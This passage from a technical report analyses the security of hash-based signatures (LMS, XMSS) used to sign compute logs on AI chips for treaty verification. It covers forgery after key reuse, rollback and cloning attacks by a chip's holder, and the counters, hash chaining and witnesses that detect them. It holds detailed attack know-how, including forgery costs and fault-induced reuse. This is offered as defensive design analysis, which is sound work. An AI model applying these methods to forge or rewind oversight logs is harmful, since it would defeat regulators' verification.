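The 2017 estimates were usually too pessimistic. For W = 256, about 99.8% of signature pairs leave more than the estimated 19.75 bits of security. One reason is that the earlier calculation averaged the chance of a forgery over all pairs, and a few pairs that make forgery much easier dominate that average. Those pairs do occur and leave less security than estimated, so Fluhrer agrees with the original conclusion that a signer must never reuse a key.

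The server that McGrew and colleagues used for their LMS timings would need about 12 hours for 2^40 attempts, if each attempt takes two SHA-256 block operations. The holder of an AI data centre has far more computing power. If it had 10,000 chips that could each make a billion attempts a second, a round number chosen for illustration, it would complete 2^40 attempts in about a tenth of a second and 2^60 in 32 hours, but 2^80 would take about 3,800 years. By that measure, forging a signature after nearly any reuse with W = 16 would take too few attempts to comfortably stop such a holder. A large enough quantum computer could use Grover's algorithm to reduce even 2^80 attempts to about 2^40 steps, which is a concern for records that must stay credible for years.

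### Why luck matters so much

For W = 16 with 256-bit hashes, the security levels form two peaks, which Fluhrer traces to the first of the three checksum digits. The checksum of a random digest averages 480 and usually lies within about 40 of that. Values from 256 to 511 start with the digit 1, and values from 512 to 767 start with 2, so about 80.3% of digests have a first checksum digit of 1 and nearly all the rest have 2. Two random digests agree on this digit 68.4% of the time.

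The attacker needs large message digits to satisfy the rule, but large message digits make the checksum small. For a typical pair of signatures, digests whose 64 message digits all pass have checksums of around 325, which is (1,4,5) in base 16. Suppose the chip signed digests with checksums of 470 and 490, or (1,13,6) and (1,14,10). The attacker then needs a second checksum digit of at least 13, but the second digit of 325 is only 4. The attacker therefore has to search for a rare digest whose message digits are each large enough to pass but have an unusually small sum.

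If the signed checksums are 470 and 530, their digits are (1,13,6) and (2,1,2). The smaller digits are 1, 1 and 2, so a checksum of 325 passes easily. A checksum at or just above 512 starts with 2 but has a small second digit, so its signature reveals an early value on the second checksum chain. Pairs like this one make up the peak with lower security. The attacker must still satisfy the rule on the message digits, which alone takes about 2^41 attempts for a typical pair.

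Because of this variation, several reuses are worse than one. If a chip reverts to its state from an hour earlier and signs 60 different checkpoints with old indexes, the attacker gets 60 pairs of signatures and can attack the weakest. Based on Fluhrer's figures for W = 256, there is a more than 99.99% chance that at least one pair needs at most 2^40 attempts.

#### When the holder can influence the second digest

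Fluhrer assumes that the two digests are random and unrelated, because the signer adds an unpredictable randomizer to each message. This still holds for LMS after a reuse, but the XMSS method that Huelsing and colleagues specify produces the same randomizer whenever the chip uses the same index. The holder learns that randomizer from the first signature. If the chip is then made to go back and reuse the index, the holder can compute the digest of each possible checkpoint in advance.

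A holder who can also predict the exact contents of the next checkpoint could try many small changes to the chip's workload and run the version with the most damaging digest. The holder could then get the equivalent of (2,0) in the toy example without relying on luck. The feature that makes it harmless for XMSS to sign the same checkpoint twice is therefore a weakness when the second checkpoint is different.

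A chip could avoid both problems by deriving the randomizer from the secret key, the index and the checkpoint. The same checkpoint would always give the same signature, while a different one would get a randomizer the holder couldn't predict. NIST leaves some room for this in XMSS, where it says any secure method of generating random values could produce the randomizer, but for LMS it requires a fresh value from an approved random generator.

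### Choosing digests that survive a reuse

A signer can limit the damage from a later key reuse by being selective about the digests it signs. *Signing It Twice* (Duif and Meijer, 2026) proposes repeating the randomized hashing until the digest has certain properties. If the signer then reuses the key once, at least 80 bits of security remain in 99% of cases. The paper describes this as an improvement of 49 bits, which implies that without the selection, only 31 bits would be guaranteed in 99% of cases, or a minute and a half of work for the server mentioned above. The method takes 1.4 million hashes on average, although far fewer give only slightly lower security.

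A simple filter shows why this can help. Suppose a signer with W = 16 accepts only digests with a checksum of 511, whose digits are (1,15,15). About one random digest in 130 qualifies. After a reuse, the attacker needs a checksum whose last two digits are both 15, so it must be 511 or 767. Large message digits usually give a checksum of around 325, far below either value. Duif and Meijer's search takes about 10,000 times as many attempts as this filter, so it can be much more selective.

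An AI chip that signs one checkpoint a minute could probably run the full search for every checkpoint. LMS puts 54 bytes in front of the message, so each attempt takes two block operations even for a short checkpoint. A security block that performs a million block operations a second would need about 2.8 seconds per signature on average, or roughly 5% of its time. One signature in a hundred would take more than 13 seconds. A security block ten times slower would spend nearly half of every minute searching. With hourly checkpoints, the search time would be negligible, but at one checkpoint a second, even the faster security block couldn't keep up.

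The verifier would not have to change, because it accepts any randomizer. The method suits LMS better than XMSS, because an XMSS chip that follows the usual derivation has only one randomizer per index and so has no others to try. Even for LMS, it is unclear whether a chip that discards nearly all its random values would still meet NIST's requirement for generating them.

This protection would help against accidents, but it is weak against a holder who deliberately causes reuse. The guarantee covers only one reuse of each key, and a holder who has found a way to rewind the chip can do it again to get a third and fourth signature. Even a single rewind that affects 60 indexes has a 45% chance of leaving at least one pair with less than 80 bits. A designer with a limited budget should spend it on a reliable counter first.

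### Reuse in upper and lower trees

If the reused key signs checkpoints directly, the attacker can forge checkpoints only at that index. The neighbouring one-time keys may come from the same seed, but the signatures reveal only values from the reused key's hash chains, and the attacker cannot compute the seed from those values.

Reusing a key in an upper tree does much more damage because it lets an attacker forge a signature on a substitute lower tree, much as a thief with the upper seed could. The attacker has to search only once for a substitute whose signature can be forged, and can then sign checkpoints with the substitute's own keys.

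In HSS, the attacker can build one substitute tree and try different randomizers until its public key has a suitable digest. XMSS^MT uses no randomizer for lower roots, so the attacker needs a new root for each attempt. Building a whole tree each time would be slow, but Fluhrer describes how the attacker can build only the left half and use an arbitrary value in place of the right half. Computing a new root then takes only a change to that value and one tree hash. The attacker can use the keys in the left half, with the arbitrary value as the last node of each authentication path. To cover the other indexes, the attacker could repeat the search with a genuine right half and an arbitrary left.

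The number of checkpoints at risk depends on the height of the lower tree:

| Reused key | Indexes open to forgery | Period at one checkpoint a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Key that signs checkpoints | 1 | 1 minute |
| Upper key over an HSS tree of height 5 | 32 | 32 minutes |
| Upper key over an HSS tree of height 10 | 1,024 | 17 hours |
| Upper key over an HSS tree of height 15 | 32,768 | 23 days |
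| Upper key in XMSS^MT with two layers of height 20 | 1,048,576 | 2 years |

The HSS rows assume that the verifier checks the height of the lower tree. McGrew and colleagues forbid the signer to change parameters within a level, but they note that their verification procedure would accept such a change. An attacker could therefore attach a substitute tree of height 25 to a key whose lower trees should have height 10, and produce 33.6 million signatures instead of 1,024. Verification software for compute logs should reject any lower tree whose parameters differ from those on record.

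#### How an upper key comes to sign twice

Upper keys sign rarely, so accidental reuse is less likely, but a chip can reuse one without turning back its counter. This can happen if an attacker disturbs the chip while it recalculates a lower root. Boy, Purnal and colleagues (2025) showed in *SLasH-DSA* that this attack works in practice on SLH-DSA, a stateless relative of XMSS that also uses trees to sign other trees. They used Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing nearby rows, and forged signatures without physical access to the machine.

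The attacker doesn't need to know the corrupted root. Fluhrer explains that the attacker can recover the unknown digits by comparing the two signatures chain by chain, hashing the earlier value in each chain forward until it matches the later one. The number of steps is the difference between the two digits.

HSS also makes it possible to reuse a key through an ordinary implementation mistake. A comment in the code of purecrypto, a cryptographic library written in Rust, warns that signing the same lower public key again with a different randomizer is a catastrophic reuse. The new randomizer changes the digest even though the message is the same. A chip that made a new upper signature with a new randomizer for every checkpoint would use each upper key 1,024 times over a lower tree of height 10. With W = 256, each message chain would then have a 98% chance of having revealed its secret starting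 value, and forgery would take almost no computation.

The library prevents this by deriving the upper randomizer from the secret seed and the public key it is signing, so signing that key again produces an identical signature. A chip that follows SP 800-208 has to generate the randomizer randomly, so it must instead store the upper signature and reuse it, as the standard requires. Reusing it also defeats the fault attack, provided the chip checks that the stored signature is correct before using it.

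### How hash chaining limits a forger

A forged signature on an old checkpoint is not enough to change a chained log. Suppose the chip has signed 500 checkpoints and used index 200 twice. The attacker can sign a false checkpoint with index 200, but its hash won't match the one stored in the genuine checkpoint 201. To repair the chain, the attacker would have to sign a new version of checkpoint 201, which they can't do because the chip has used that key only once, or find a false checkpoint 200 with the same hash as the genuine one, which is infeasible.

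In a log without chaining, the attacker could swap the false checkpoint for the true one even years later. In a chained log, the attacker has to discard everything after index 200 and present the false checkpoint as the last. This fails if the verifier has already received any later checkpoint. If the verifier hasn't, the holder still has to explain why the chip apparently stopped 300 checkpoints ago.

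An attacker can therefore rewrite the log from some point only if it can re-sign or remove every checkpoint after that point. The danger is greatest just after a long reuse. Suppose the chip goes back from index 500 to index 440 and signs 60 new checkpoints, so it has used each of the last 60 indexes twice. An attacker might rewrite the whole hour, but to keep all 60 checkpoints it has to break every pair, including the hardest. With W = 16, there is a 57% chance that at least one pair keeps 80 bits of security. The attacker can still break the weakest pair, put a false checkpoint there and drop every checkpoint after it. Once the chip signs index 500 for the first time, the new checkpoint commits to one version of the past hour, and any other version has to end before it.

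The same limit applies when an attacker substitutes a lower tree. If upper key 300 has signed two roots, the attacker can write up to 1,024 false checkpoints, but the first genuine checkpoint from tree 301 commits to the last genuine one from tree 300. A reused upper key is therefore much less dangerous than a stolen upper seed, which would let the thief replace tree 301 and all later trees too. The limit depends on the height of the lower tree, which is another reason to check it. With a substitute tree of height 25, a holder could hide the chip's real checkpoints and continue the false log for 64 years at one checkpoint a minute without another upper key.

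Chaining protects the log in this way only if the chip itself stores the hash of its latest checkpoint. If it reads the previous checkpoint from storage that the holder controls, the holder can forge the newest one, replace the original with it, and let the chip sign a successor that commits to the forgery. The chip should therefore keep the latest hash, which takes 32 bytes, in the same protected memory as the counter.

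The chain also weakens a holder's excuse that someone else forged an incriminating checkpoint. Anyone with the two signatures could have forged it, including a regulator or a competitor. But if later checkpoints commit to the incriminating one and the chip used their keys only once, a forger could not have added it afterwards. The holder could make that excuse only for checkpoints at the end of the log or in a stretch where every later key was also reused.

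## How crashes, rollback and cloning cause reuse

A chip reuses a one-time key when its record of used indexes is out of date, or when two signers work from the same record. The table shows four ways this can happen. In each, the counter holds the next unused index.

| Cause | What happens | Indexes used twice |
|---|---|---|
| Lost update | The chip signs with 41, but the power fails before it stores 42. It restarts at 41 and signs again. | 41 |
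| Restored old state | The chip has signed up to 499. Someone puts back its memory from when the counter stood at 440, and it signs 440 to 499 again. | 440 to 499 |
| Two live copies | Someone copies the key when the counter stands at 500. One copy signs 500, 501 and 502, and the other signs 500 and 501. | 500 and 501 |
| Concurrent requests | Two requests both read 700 before either stores 701, and both sign with 700. | 700 |

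*State Management for Hash-Based Signatures* (McGrew, Kampanakis and colleagues, 2016) calls a lost update a synchronization failure and groups restored backups and live copies together as cloning. For a compute log, those two are worth separating. After someone restores an old state, there is still only one signer, and the reuse stops once its counter passes the old maximum, which is 500 in the example. Two live copies can keep reusing each other's indexes until the key runs out, and nothing in either copy shows that the other exists. A counter that cannot go back would prevent reuse when an old state is restored to the same chip, but a copy of the key in another device would have its own counter.

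### Accidents that need no attacker

An ordinary computer can easily lose an update. When a program saves a file, the operating system usually keeps the new data in working memory for a while, and the disk may then cache it before writing it. Cooper and colleagues warn that a signer that releases a signature during this delay may reuse the same key after a crash. Programs can force the data through each layer, but the commands vary with the operating system and the drive. McGrew and colleagues consider it safest to read the stored value back and compare it, which works only if the value is read from the disk and not from a cache.

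A chip with its own counter memory avoids most of these layers, but a power cut can still interrupt a write halfway. Suppose a two-byte counter moves from 255 to 256 (00 FF to 01 00 in hexadecimal). If the chip writes the second byte first and then loses power, the memory holds 00 00 and the chip starts again from index 0. Had it written the first byte first, the memory would hold 01 FF, or 511, and the chip would only skip 255 indexes. A designer can prevent such errors by keeping two copies of the counter, each with a checksum, and always overwriting the older one.

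Concurrent requests can cause reuse without any crash. For example, a chip might begin a scheduled checkpoint just as a verifier's question requires another signature. A single queue inside the signing module prevents this kind of reuse. The problem can be harder to see in software. Wiggers and colleagues note that when a program splits into two processes, both can end up with the same signing state.

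A snapshot of a virtual machine does the same for a whole simulated computer, including keys held only in its working memory. Data centres use virtual machines heavily, so the signer for a compute log cannot safely run as ordinary software on the holder's computers.

### What a safe update requires

In ETSI's *State management for stateful authentication mechanisms* (2021), the European telecommunications standards body warns that the LMS and XMSS specifications say too little about the state. It expects an implementer who relies on them alone to meet unforeseen security problems. Wiggers and colleagues, whose guidance appeared in September 2026 as RFC 10033, fill part of this gap with four rules borrowed from database design:

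- Updates are atomic, so each one either happens completely or leaves the state unchanged.
- They are consistent, so the counter moves only from one valid value to a later one, and no part of the system ever sees a conflicting value.
- They are isolated, so overlapping operations cannot interfere. In the example with two requests, the second would have to wait until the first had stored 701.
- They are durable, so a stored value survives crashes, power loss and device failure.

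The signer must also update the state irrevocably before it releases the signature. A log-signing chip could meet these rules with four steps:

1. Store i + 1 in the counter and confirm that the write succeeded.
2. Sign the checkpoint with index i.
3. Save the signature and the checkpoint's hash together in permanent memory.
4. Release the signature.

If the power fails during step 2, the chip wastes index i and signs with i + 1 after the restart. If the power fails between steps 3 and 4, the chip releases the saved signature after the restart instead of making a new one. Without step 3, the chip might lose its record of a checkpoint it had released, or build on one that nobody outside had received.

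Cooper and colleagues would also let the chip compute the signature before storing the index, as long as it stores the index before releasing anything. Storing the index first is safer for a log, because a holder who can take measurements from the chip while it computes might learn part of an unreleased signature and then make the chip use the same key again.

A small critical record is easier to update in one step. An XMSS index takes 4 bytes, according to McGrew and colleagues, and the record grows to 36 bytes if the chip also replaces a 32-byte seed after each signature. One common method of preparing authentication paths can add as many as 1,664 bytes for a tree of height 16. Those bytes are public tree nodes, so the chip can leave them out of the critical record and recompute them if a crash damages them.

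The four rules deal with lost updates and concurrent requests, but not with someone restoring an old state. A copy from an hour ago is complete, valid and safely stored, so it passes the signer's checks. This is one reason Wiggers and colleagues recommend dedicated hardware with a counter that resists rollback. They consider such resistance difficult to achieve with software alone.

### Reserving indexes in blocks

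A signer can reduce the risk of lost updates by storing a counter value ahead of its actual position. McGrew and colleagues call this state reservation. For example, if the stored counter is 1,000, the chip changes it to 1,064 before signing anything, which reserves the 64 indexes from 1,000 to 1,063. It then keeps its exact position in working memory.

After 23 signatures, with indexes 1,000 to 1,022, the power fails and the chip loses its position. When it restarts, it reads 1,064 from permanent memory, reserves the next block by storing 1,128, and signs with index 1,064. It never uses the 41 indexes from 1,023 to 1,063, which wastes some capacity but avoids reusing a key. The chip must write each reservation to permanent memory before it signs with the block's first index, or a crash could make it reuse the whole block.

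The next table shows the maximum number of indexes that restarts could waste in ten years, assuming every restart loses a whole block. The percentages are shares of the 2^25 signatures one key can make.

| Restarts | Blocks of 64 | Blocks of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| One a month | 7,700 (0.02%) | 123,000 (0.4%) |
| One a day | 234,000 (0.7%) | 3.7 million (11%) |
| One an hour | 5.6 million (17%) | The key runs out in under four years |

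A signer with a multi-tree key can reserve indexes one lower tree at a time. It keeps each lower tree's secret only in working memory, so after a restart it abandons the rest of that tree and uses the upper tree to sign a new one. McGrew and colleagues calculate that an upper tree with 2^16 keys could support hourly restarts for seven years, and one with 2^20 keys for more than a century. The HSS key recommended earlier has an upper tree of height 15 and lower trees of height 10, so hourly restarts would use up its upper tree in 3.7 years.

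A holder can also restart the chip on purpose. If the chip reserves 1,024 indexes each time it starts signing, one restart every two minutes would use up a key with 2^25 signatures in 45 days. The minimum signing interval suggested earlier would not prevent this, because the chip loses most of the indexes without using them. If the chip reserved 64 indexes at a time, the same attack would take two years.

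Reservation is most useful for a signer that signs too often to write to permanent memory before every signature. A chip that signs once a minute has ample time for a write that takes a few milliseconds, and it has to save the hash of each new checkpoint anyway. Small reserved blocks, or none, are better for such a log.

Reservation does not prevent reuse from restored states or live copies. If someone restores memory saved before the chip stored 1,064, the chip reserves 1,000 to 1,063 again. McGrew and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

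### When the holder wants reuse

Precautions for firmware signing are designed for a signer who wants to avoid reuse and for failures that happen at random. The holder of an AI chip may want a failure and can choose when it happens.

Suppose a badly designed chip signs once a minute and leaves a gap of one millisecond between releasing the signature and storing the new index. A power cut at a random moment has a 1 in 60,000 chance of falling in that gap. A single chip that loses power once a month would reuse a key about once in 5,000 years, so a tester would probably never notice the fault. A cluster of 100,000 such chips would average one or two accidental reuses a month. A holder who could time the power cut precisely might need only a few attempts to cause reuse on any chip it chose, and could then claim that the reuse was another accident.

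The holder also controls the chip's voltage, temperature and any memory outside the protected module. It can repeat an attempt thousands of times, practise on spare chips, and discard the ones it damages. A low failure rate in normal use is therefore weak evidence that a chip is safe. A designer has to look for any condition that would make the chip use an index twice, even one that is unlikely to arise by chance.

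Baker and colleagues set an even stricter standard, that verification of an international agreement should work against states determined to hide violations. They see severe security problems with on-chip logging, including suppliers the verifier cannot trust. A supplier could build in a hidden way to reset the counter, so the verifier would have to examine the design and check that the manufactured chip matches it.

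### A second history and a forged one

Suppose a holder spends an hour on forbidden training while the chip signs checkpoints 440 to 499. The holder then rolls the chip back to its state before that hour. This rollback can harm the log in two ways.

The holder can create a second history by running an hour of permitted work. The chip measures this work correctly and signs a new set of checkpoints with indexes 440 to 499. If the holder deletes the first set, every remaining signature is genuine and every remaining entry describes work the chip did. This is possible with any signature scheme, because a signature does not show whether the chip also signed a different continuation of the same log.

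If checkpoints follow a timer that the holder cannot speed up, making a second history takes as long as the period it replaces. To hide a month of training, the holder would have to run harmless work on the chip for another month. The new checkpoints would carry later dates unless the holder also turned back the chip's clock.

Rollback also lets the holder forge checkpoints that the meter never produced, without extracting the chip's key. The holder now has two different signatures from each of 60 one-time keys, and for many of these pairs a data centre has enough computing power to forge a third signature. The forged checkpoint could report no activity or a different type of work. The forgery must still fit into the hash chain, which limits how much of the log the holder can change.

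With most other signature schemes, a chip restored to an earlier state still signs only what its meter measures. LMS and XMSS lose this protection because they sign with keys that are each safe for only one message. The difference is smaller for some elliptic-curve signatures. Wiggers and colleagues note that an ECDSA signer must never reuse a secret number called a nonce. If a rollback also restored the chip's random number generator, the signer might repeat a nonce, and anyone could then compute its private key from the two signatures. A signer can avoid this by deriving the nonce from the private key and the message. LMS and XMSS have no equally complete remedy for a reused index.

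With LMS, if the random number generator returns to an earlier state along with the counter, the chip may repeat the randomizer from the first signature. The holder could then choose the most damaging digest, as it can with XMSS. To prevent this, the chip should collect fresh randomness after every restart.

A counter that cannot go back prevents the forgeries, but it may not prevent the second history. If the counter stays at 500 but the holder restores the chip's record of its latest checkpoint to number 439, the chip will sign checkpoint 500 with checkpoint 439 as its predecessor. The chip reuses no key, but the log now omits an hour. This is another reason to keep the latest checkpoint's hash in the same protected memory as the counter.

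### Old copies of erased secrets

Rollback can also defeat the forward-secure designs described earlier. Suppose someone copies the memory of the eight-key chip when its counter is at 2. The chip then erases its secret state s_2, but anyone who can read the copy can still get s_2 from it and compute s_3 and every later state.

Encryption alone does not solve this. The holder can copy the encrypted memory and put it back later, even without being able to read it. The chip would decrypt the old data with its built-in key and find a valid state. A designer could add a version number to the encrypted data and have the chip compare it with a hardware counter, so that the chip rejects the old copy.

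But a version number does not restore forward security. If the holder keeps the old copy and extracts the chip's built-in encryption key four years later, it can decrypt the old secrets itself, whether or not the chip would accept them.

The problem is especially serious if the factory signs all of a chip's lower trees. Ten years of per-minute checkpoints require about 164 KB of seeds. A designer might prefer to keep these encrypted in a larger memory beside the security module. If one permanent key encrypts them all, the chip's holder can copy that memory on the first day, break into the module in year four, and recover every seed the chip has ever had.

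The chip can prevent this by changing the encryption key as it goes. Writing K_j for the key that encrypts the seed of tree j, the factory computes

K_(j+1) = H(K_j)

and encrypts each seed with its own key. The chip stores only the current K_j, which takes 32 bytes, and overwrites it when it moves to the next tree. A thief who breaks in during tree 300 finds K_300 and can compute all the later keys, but would have to reverse the hash function to get K_299. The encrypted seeds of finished trees are then useless, however many copies the holder has made.

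This reduces the secure storage needed from 164 KB to 32 bytes, but the chip must still keep those 32 bytes where nobody can copy or restore them. The standard by Cooper and colleagues also forbids a signing module from exporting secret key material, even in encrypted form, so a conforming design would have to treat the larger memory as part of the module and protect it accordingly.

### What the hardware has to provide

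SP 800-208 already contains rules against several causes of reuse, but a log needs more than each rule provides:

| Rule for signing modules | What it helps to prevent | What a log still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Store the new index before releasing a signature | Lost updates | An index that nobody can put back |
| Store it before accepting another request | Concurrent signing with one index | A single queue for all kinds of request |
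| Never export private keys | Two live copies | Secrets that work in only one chip |
| Physical security at Level 3 or higher, on a scale of four | Copying or restoring memory by force | Resistance to an owner with years of access |
| No bypass mode, and software that users cannot freely change | Software that evades the other rules | The verifier's approval of any update |

Any module that signs must also be able to generate keys, and its source of randomness must be inside its physical boundary. The module can therefore create the chip's key internally, so that no copy exists elsewhere. Cooper and colleagues caution that these rules prevent many causes of accidental reuse but do not replace careful design.

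The standard's most important omission for a log is that it does not require a counter that cannot go back. It requires permanent storage for the index and forbids reuse in general terms, but Cooper and colleagues mention monotonic counters only as advice, saying that one "may be very helpful" where a module has it. The counters they describe increase every time the module reads them, so two requests would receive 700 and 701 even if they arrived almost together, and a crash after the read would waste an index without repeating it. A monotonic counter should be mandatory for a compute log.

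A chip can implement such a counter with fuses, tiny elements that change permanently when burned. It could burn one fuse at the start of each lower tree of 1,024 signatures and keep its position within the tree in working memory. After a power cut, it would abandon that tree and burn the next fuse. Ten years of per-minute checkpoints would take about 5,140 fuses, plus at most one for each restart, so a chip that restarted every day would need fewer than 9,000. Burning a fuse for every signature would be impractical, because it would take more than five million.

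A holder could use up the fuses by restarting the chip repeatedly, and the chip would then have to stop working. The latest checkpoint's hash would also still be in rewritable memory, so a holder could replace it with an older one. If the chip stored the tree's number with the hash and checked that number against the fuses, the holder could remove only checkpoints from the latest tree, which cover up to 17 hours of records. Preventing that too would require rewritable memory that resists rollback.

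The chip must bind its secrets to the counter and to itself. If every chip of one model encrypted its stored state with the same key, a holder could copy the state to another chip and have two live copies without reading the secret. An encryption key unique to each chip prevents this, as long as the key never leaves the module.

NIST may relax the ban on exporting keys, a plan Moody announced in *Update on SP 800-208* (2024). In response, Sebastien Riou of the cryptography company PQShield proposed separating the secret seed from the counter, so that operators could back up the seed like any other key and manage the counter in new ways. Simo Sorce of Red Hat objected that this would make reuse of the seed more likely, and Mike Ounsworth agreed that two systems using one tree with different counters would be "the worst of all worlds". According to ICMC's *Making Stateful Hash-Based Signatures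 Usable* (2026), an announcement for an April 2026 conference talk, NIST was still working on the revision and considered some of the present limits impractical.

Sorce and Ounsworth's objection is stronger for a compute log, because the person restoring the seed may want the counters to differ. A log-signing chip also has little need for a backup. Even if the revised standard permits export, the verifier should insist on a chip with no export function, since a later firmware update might re-enable a disabled export function.

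## What a verifier can detect from the log

Every LMS or XMSS signature carries its index, so a verifier who has all of a chip's signatures can look for indexes that appear twice or not at all. Wiggers and colleagues call the search for duplicates trivial and point to Certificate Transparency as an existing public record that would make it possible. Andrey Jivsov noted in the forum thread Moody started that the state is a single public number that only goes up, and that anyone can audit it from the signatures. For a compute log, however, the verifier gets the signatures from the holder, who may leave some out.

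### Duplicates, gaps and silence

Suppose a chip signs one checkpoint a minute and the verifier already has index 440. The next delivery could contain any of these problems:

| Problem | Indexes received | Innocent cause | Offence that looks the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | 441, 442, 442, 443 | A power cut made the chip lose an update | The holder rewound or copied the chip |
| Gap | 441, 442, 446, 447 | A power cut made the chip lose reserved indexes | The holder is withholding 443 to 445 |
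| Silence | 441, 442 | The chip, its key or the network has failed | The holder is withholding everything after 442 |

A lost update normally repeats only the latest index. A run of repeats, such as 441, 442, 441, 442, suggests that someone restored an old state or made a second copy of the key.

The verifier also has to compare what the chip signed, because an index can appear more than once in the log without having been reused. Two identical copies of a signature are harmless, and checkpoints from the same HSS lower tree share one upper signature. But two different upper signatures with the same index mean that the chip reused that index.

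If the log jumps from checkpoint 442 to checkpoint 446, the verifier can use the hash chain to check whether checkpoints are missing. Checkpoint 446 contains the hash of its predecessor. If the verifier has no checkpoint with that hash, the chip signed another checkpoint after 442 and the holder has withheld it. If the hash belongs to 442, the chip's record shows no checkpoint between the two. That record is reliable only if the holder cannot restore an old copy of it.

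The verifier can also check the size of the gap. The chip in the earlier example, which reserved 64 indexes at a time, jumped from 1,022 to 1,064 after a power cut. Such a chip always resumes at the start of a block, so a power cut would not explain a jump from 1,022 to 1,050. Dates help too, if the holder cannot change the chip's clock. Signing the 41 missing checkpoints would have taken 41 minutes. If index 1,022 is dated 12:00 and index 1,064 is dated 12:03, the chip cannot have signed them all. If index 1,064 is dated 12:42, the chip could have signed them all, and the verifier cannot tell whether it did or had no power during that time. A chip that reserves no blocks wastes at most one index per power cut, so the holder can blame far fewer discarded checkpoints on power cuts.

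The chip can also sign an explanation for skipped indexes. Its first checkpoint after a restart could include the notice "restart 17, last checkpoint 1,022, indexes 1,023 to 1,063 skipped after power loss". The holder cannot forge this notice without the key. But if the holder has restored an older copy of the chip's record of its latest checkpoint, the chip will sign a false notice, so the information has to come from memory that nobody can return to an earlier state. The notice also cannot show who cut the power. A verifier could count the restarts and check whether neighbouring chips restarted at the same time, as they would in a real power failure.

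If a log stops, the verifier has no later checkpoint to compare. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), proposes a private log whose operator publishes only the checkpoints. Once operators start publishing, they must declare a maximum interval between checkpoints, so the verifier can tell when one is missing and act on it.

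A careful holder would delay the log rather than stop it completely. The design note *checkpoint timestamp continued* (2021), from the transparency-log project Sigsum, describes an attacker who keeps returning the same old checkpoint and only occasionally passes on the next one. The log may have reached checkpoint f while the person monitoring it has seen only a, b and c. A verifier can catch this by comparing the date of the newest checkpoint it has received with its own clock, or by asking the chip to include a fresh random number.

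If the holder says the chip has died, the verifier can ask to examine it and, if the counter still works, read its value. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or as a procedural violation. A compute agreement could count a chip that has stopped logging as running at full speed until the holder hands it over.

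### Histories the verifier never sees

These checks cannot detect that a holder has rewound a chip if the holder shows only one of the two histories. In the earlier example, the chip signed checkpoints 440 to 499 during forbidden training (history A) and, after a rewind, signed the same indexes again during permitted work (history B). If the holder withholds A and gives the verifier only B, each index appears once and every check succeeds.

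Public logs have the same weakness. IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* warns that a misbehaving log can evade the protocol's auditing methods by showing inconsistent views to different clients. Mih explains that a log's operator can make each of two diverging versions internally consistent, and that a verifier working offline has no record of earlier versions to compare them against.

A security proof may not cover this case either. Kao (2025), in *Post-Quantum-Resilient Audit Evidence for Long-Lived Regulated Systems*, proves that a quantum-resistant log prevents equivocation, but defines equivocation as producing two valid logs with the same summary and different entries. Histories A and B end in different hashes, so a holder who produces both has not broken the scheme under that definition.

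A verifier can catch the holder only if another party received a checkpoint from history A before the rewind. Suppose a witness, an outside party that receives and keeps checkpoints, already has checkpoint 460 from history A. Checkpoint 460 from history B contradicts it, and the two signatures prove that somebody used the same one-time key twice.

*tlog witness*, a specification for public logs, requires a witness to check each new checkpoint against the last one it recorded and to return its own dated signature. Mih's draft also requires the witness to treat a failed check as evidence of tampering, never as an error to retry. A witness to an LMS log could also check that the index is higher than the last one it accepted. A service that only timestamps checkpoints would establish their dates but would not detect conflicts between them.

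Witnessing places little burden on the holder. The witness sees the log's size and timing but none of its entries. If each of 100,000 chips issued one LMS checkpoint a day, the signatures would total about 193 MB a day.

One witness may not be enough, because the holder could send different histories to different witnesses. Sigsum (2022) explained on its mailing list that a witness's signature only means that nobody has shown that witness a second version of the log, not that none exists. The verifier needs several independent witnesses and should compare their copies. For a compute log, the holder and the regulator could each choose one, so that neither could fabricate a witnessed record alone.

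### How the reporting interval limits a rewrite

Suppose a chip must report a checkpoint to a witness every R hours, and each report may arrive up to d hours after the chip signs it. The witness has a checkpoint signed at time t. The next one, signed at t + R, may arrive as late as t + R + d. Until then, the holder can rewind the chip to its state just after t and replace everything since. Any record from before t still has to match the hash that the witness has. The longest period the holder can rewrite is therefore

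W = R + d.

Mih gives the same sum as the limit on how far anyone can backdate an entry. The delay d is the verifier's deadline rather than the usual network delay, because a dishonest holder can always wait until the deadline to deliver.

The next table shows how much work 10,000 H100 chips could do in that period at peak speed, and how many times the holder would have to rewind each chip to hide 10^25 operations.

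| Longest rewrite, W | Operations by 10,000 chips | Rewinds per chip to hide 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 7.2 × 10^22 | About 140 |
| 1 day | 1.7 × 10^24 | 6 |
| 1 week | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1 |
| 30 days | 5.2 × 10^25 | 1 |
| 1 year | 6.3 × 10^26 | 1 |

With yearly inspections and no other reports, a single rewind could hide compute equal to 63 times the EU threshold. Daily reports would require the holder to successfully rewind every chip six times, or 60,000 times across the cluster.

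The limit applies to each rewind separately, and a holder who can rewind reliably could do so after every report. With daily reports, the holder could run forbidden training for 23 hours, rewind the chip, and log one hour of permitted work. Shorter reporting intervals would not reduce the total hidden this way. But a clock that the holder cannot change would show 23 missing hours, and the holder would have to claim that the chip was switched off.

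A verifier can therefore limit the total hidden computation by capping unexplained downtime. If each chip may be off for 1% of the year, or about 88 hours, 10,000 chips could hide at most 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU threshold. A larger cluster would need a tighter cap or independent evidence that the chips were off, such as power measurements.

The chip itself could also enforce the deadline by stopping work until a server acknowledges its report, as in Shavit's design. The verifier would then not need to detect late reports.

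### When the holder wants to discredit a record

Two different signatures with the same index may let an outsider forge a third, so a holder could make the chip reuse an index on purpose to escape blame. Suppose the verifier has checkpoint 460, which records forbidden training. The holder rewinds the chip, makes it sign a different checkpoint 460, publishes both signatures and claims that the verifier's copy is a forgery. Later checkpoints that commit to the original weaken this claim, but the holder may have made the chip reuse the keys for those checkpoints too.

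The order of events can settle the dispute, because a forger needs both signatures before making a third. If a witness signed and dated the original at 9:21 and the chip reused the index after 10:00, nobody could have forged the original from that pair. The holder could maintain the claim of forgery only by admitting to another, earlier reuse.

Under the log's rules, the earliest witnessed checkpoint for each index should therefore stand, whatever appears later. Index reuse should also be a violation in itself, so that a holder gains nothing by causing it. If no witness saw either version of a checkpoint, the verifier could count the whole disputed period as work at full speed.

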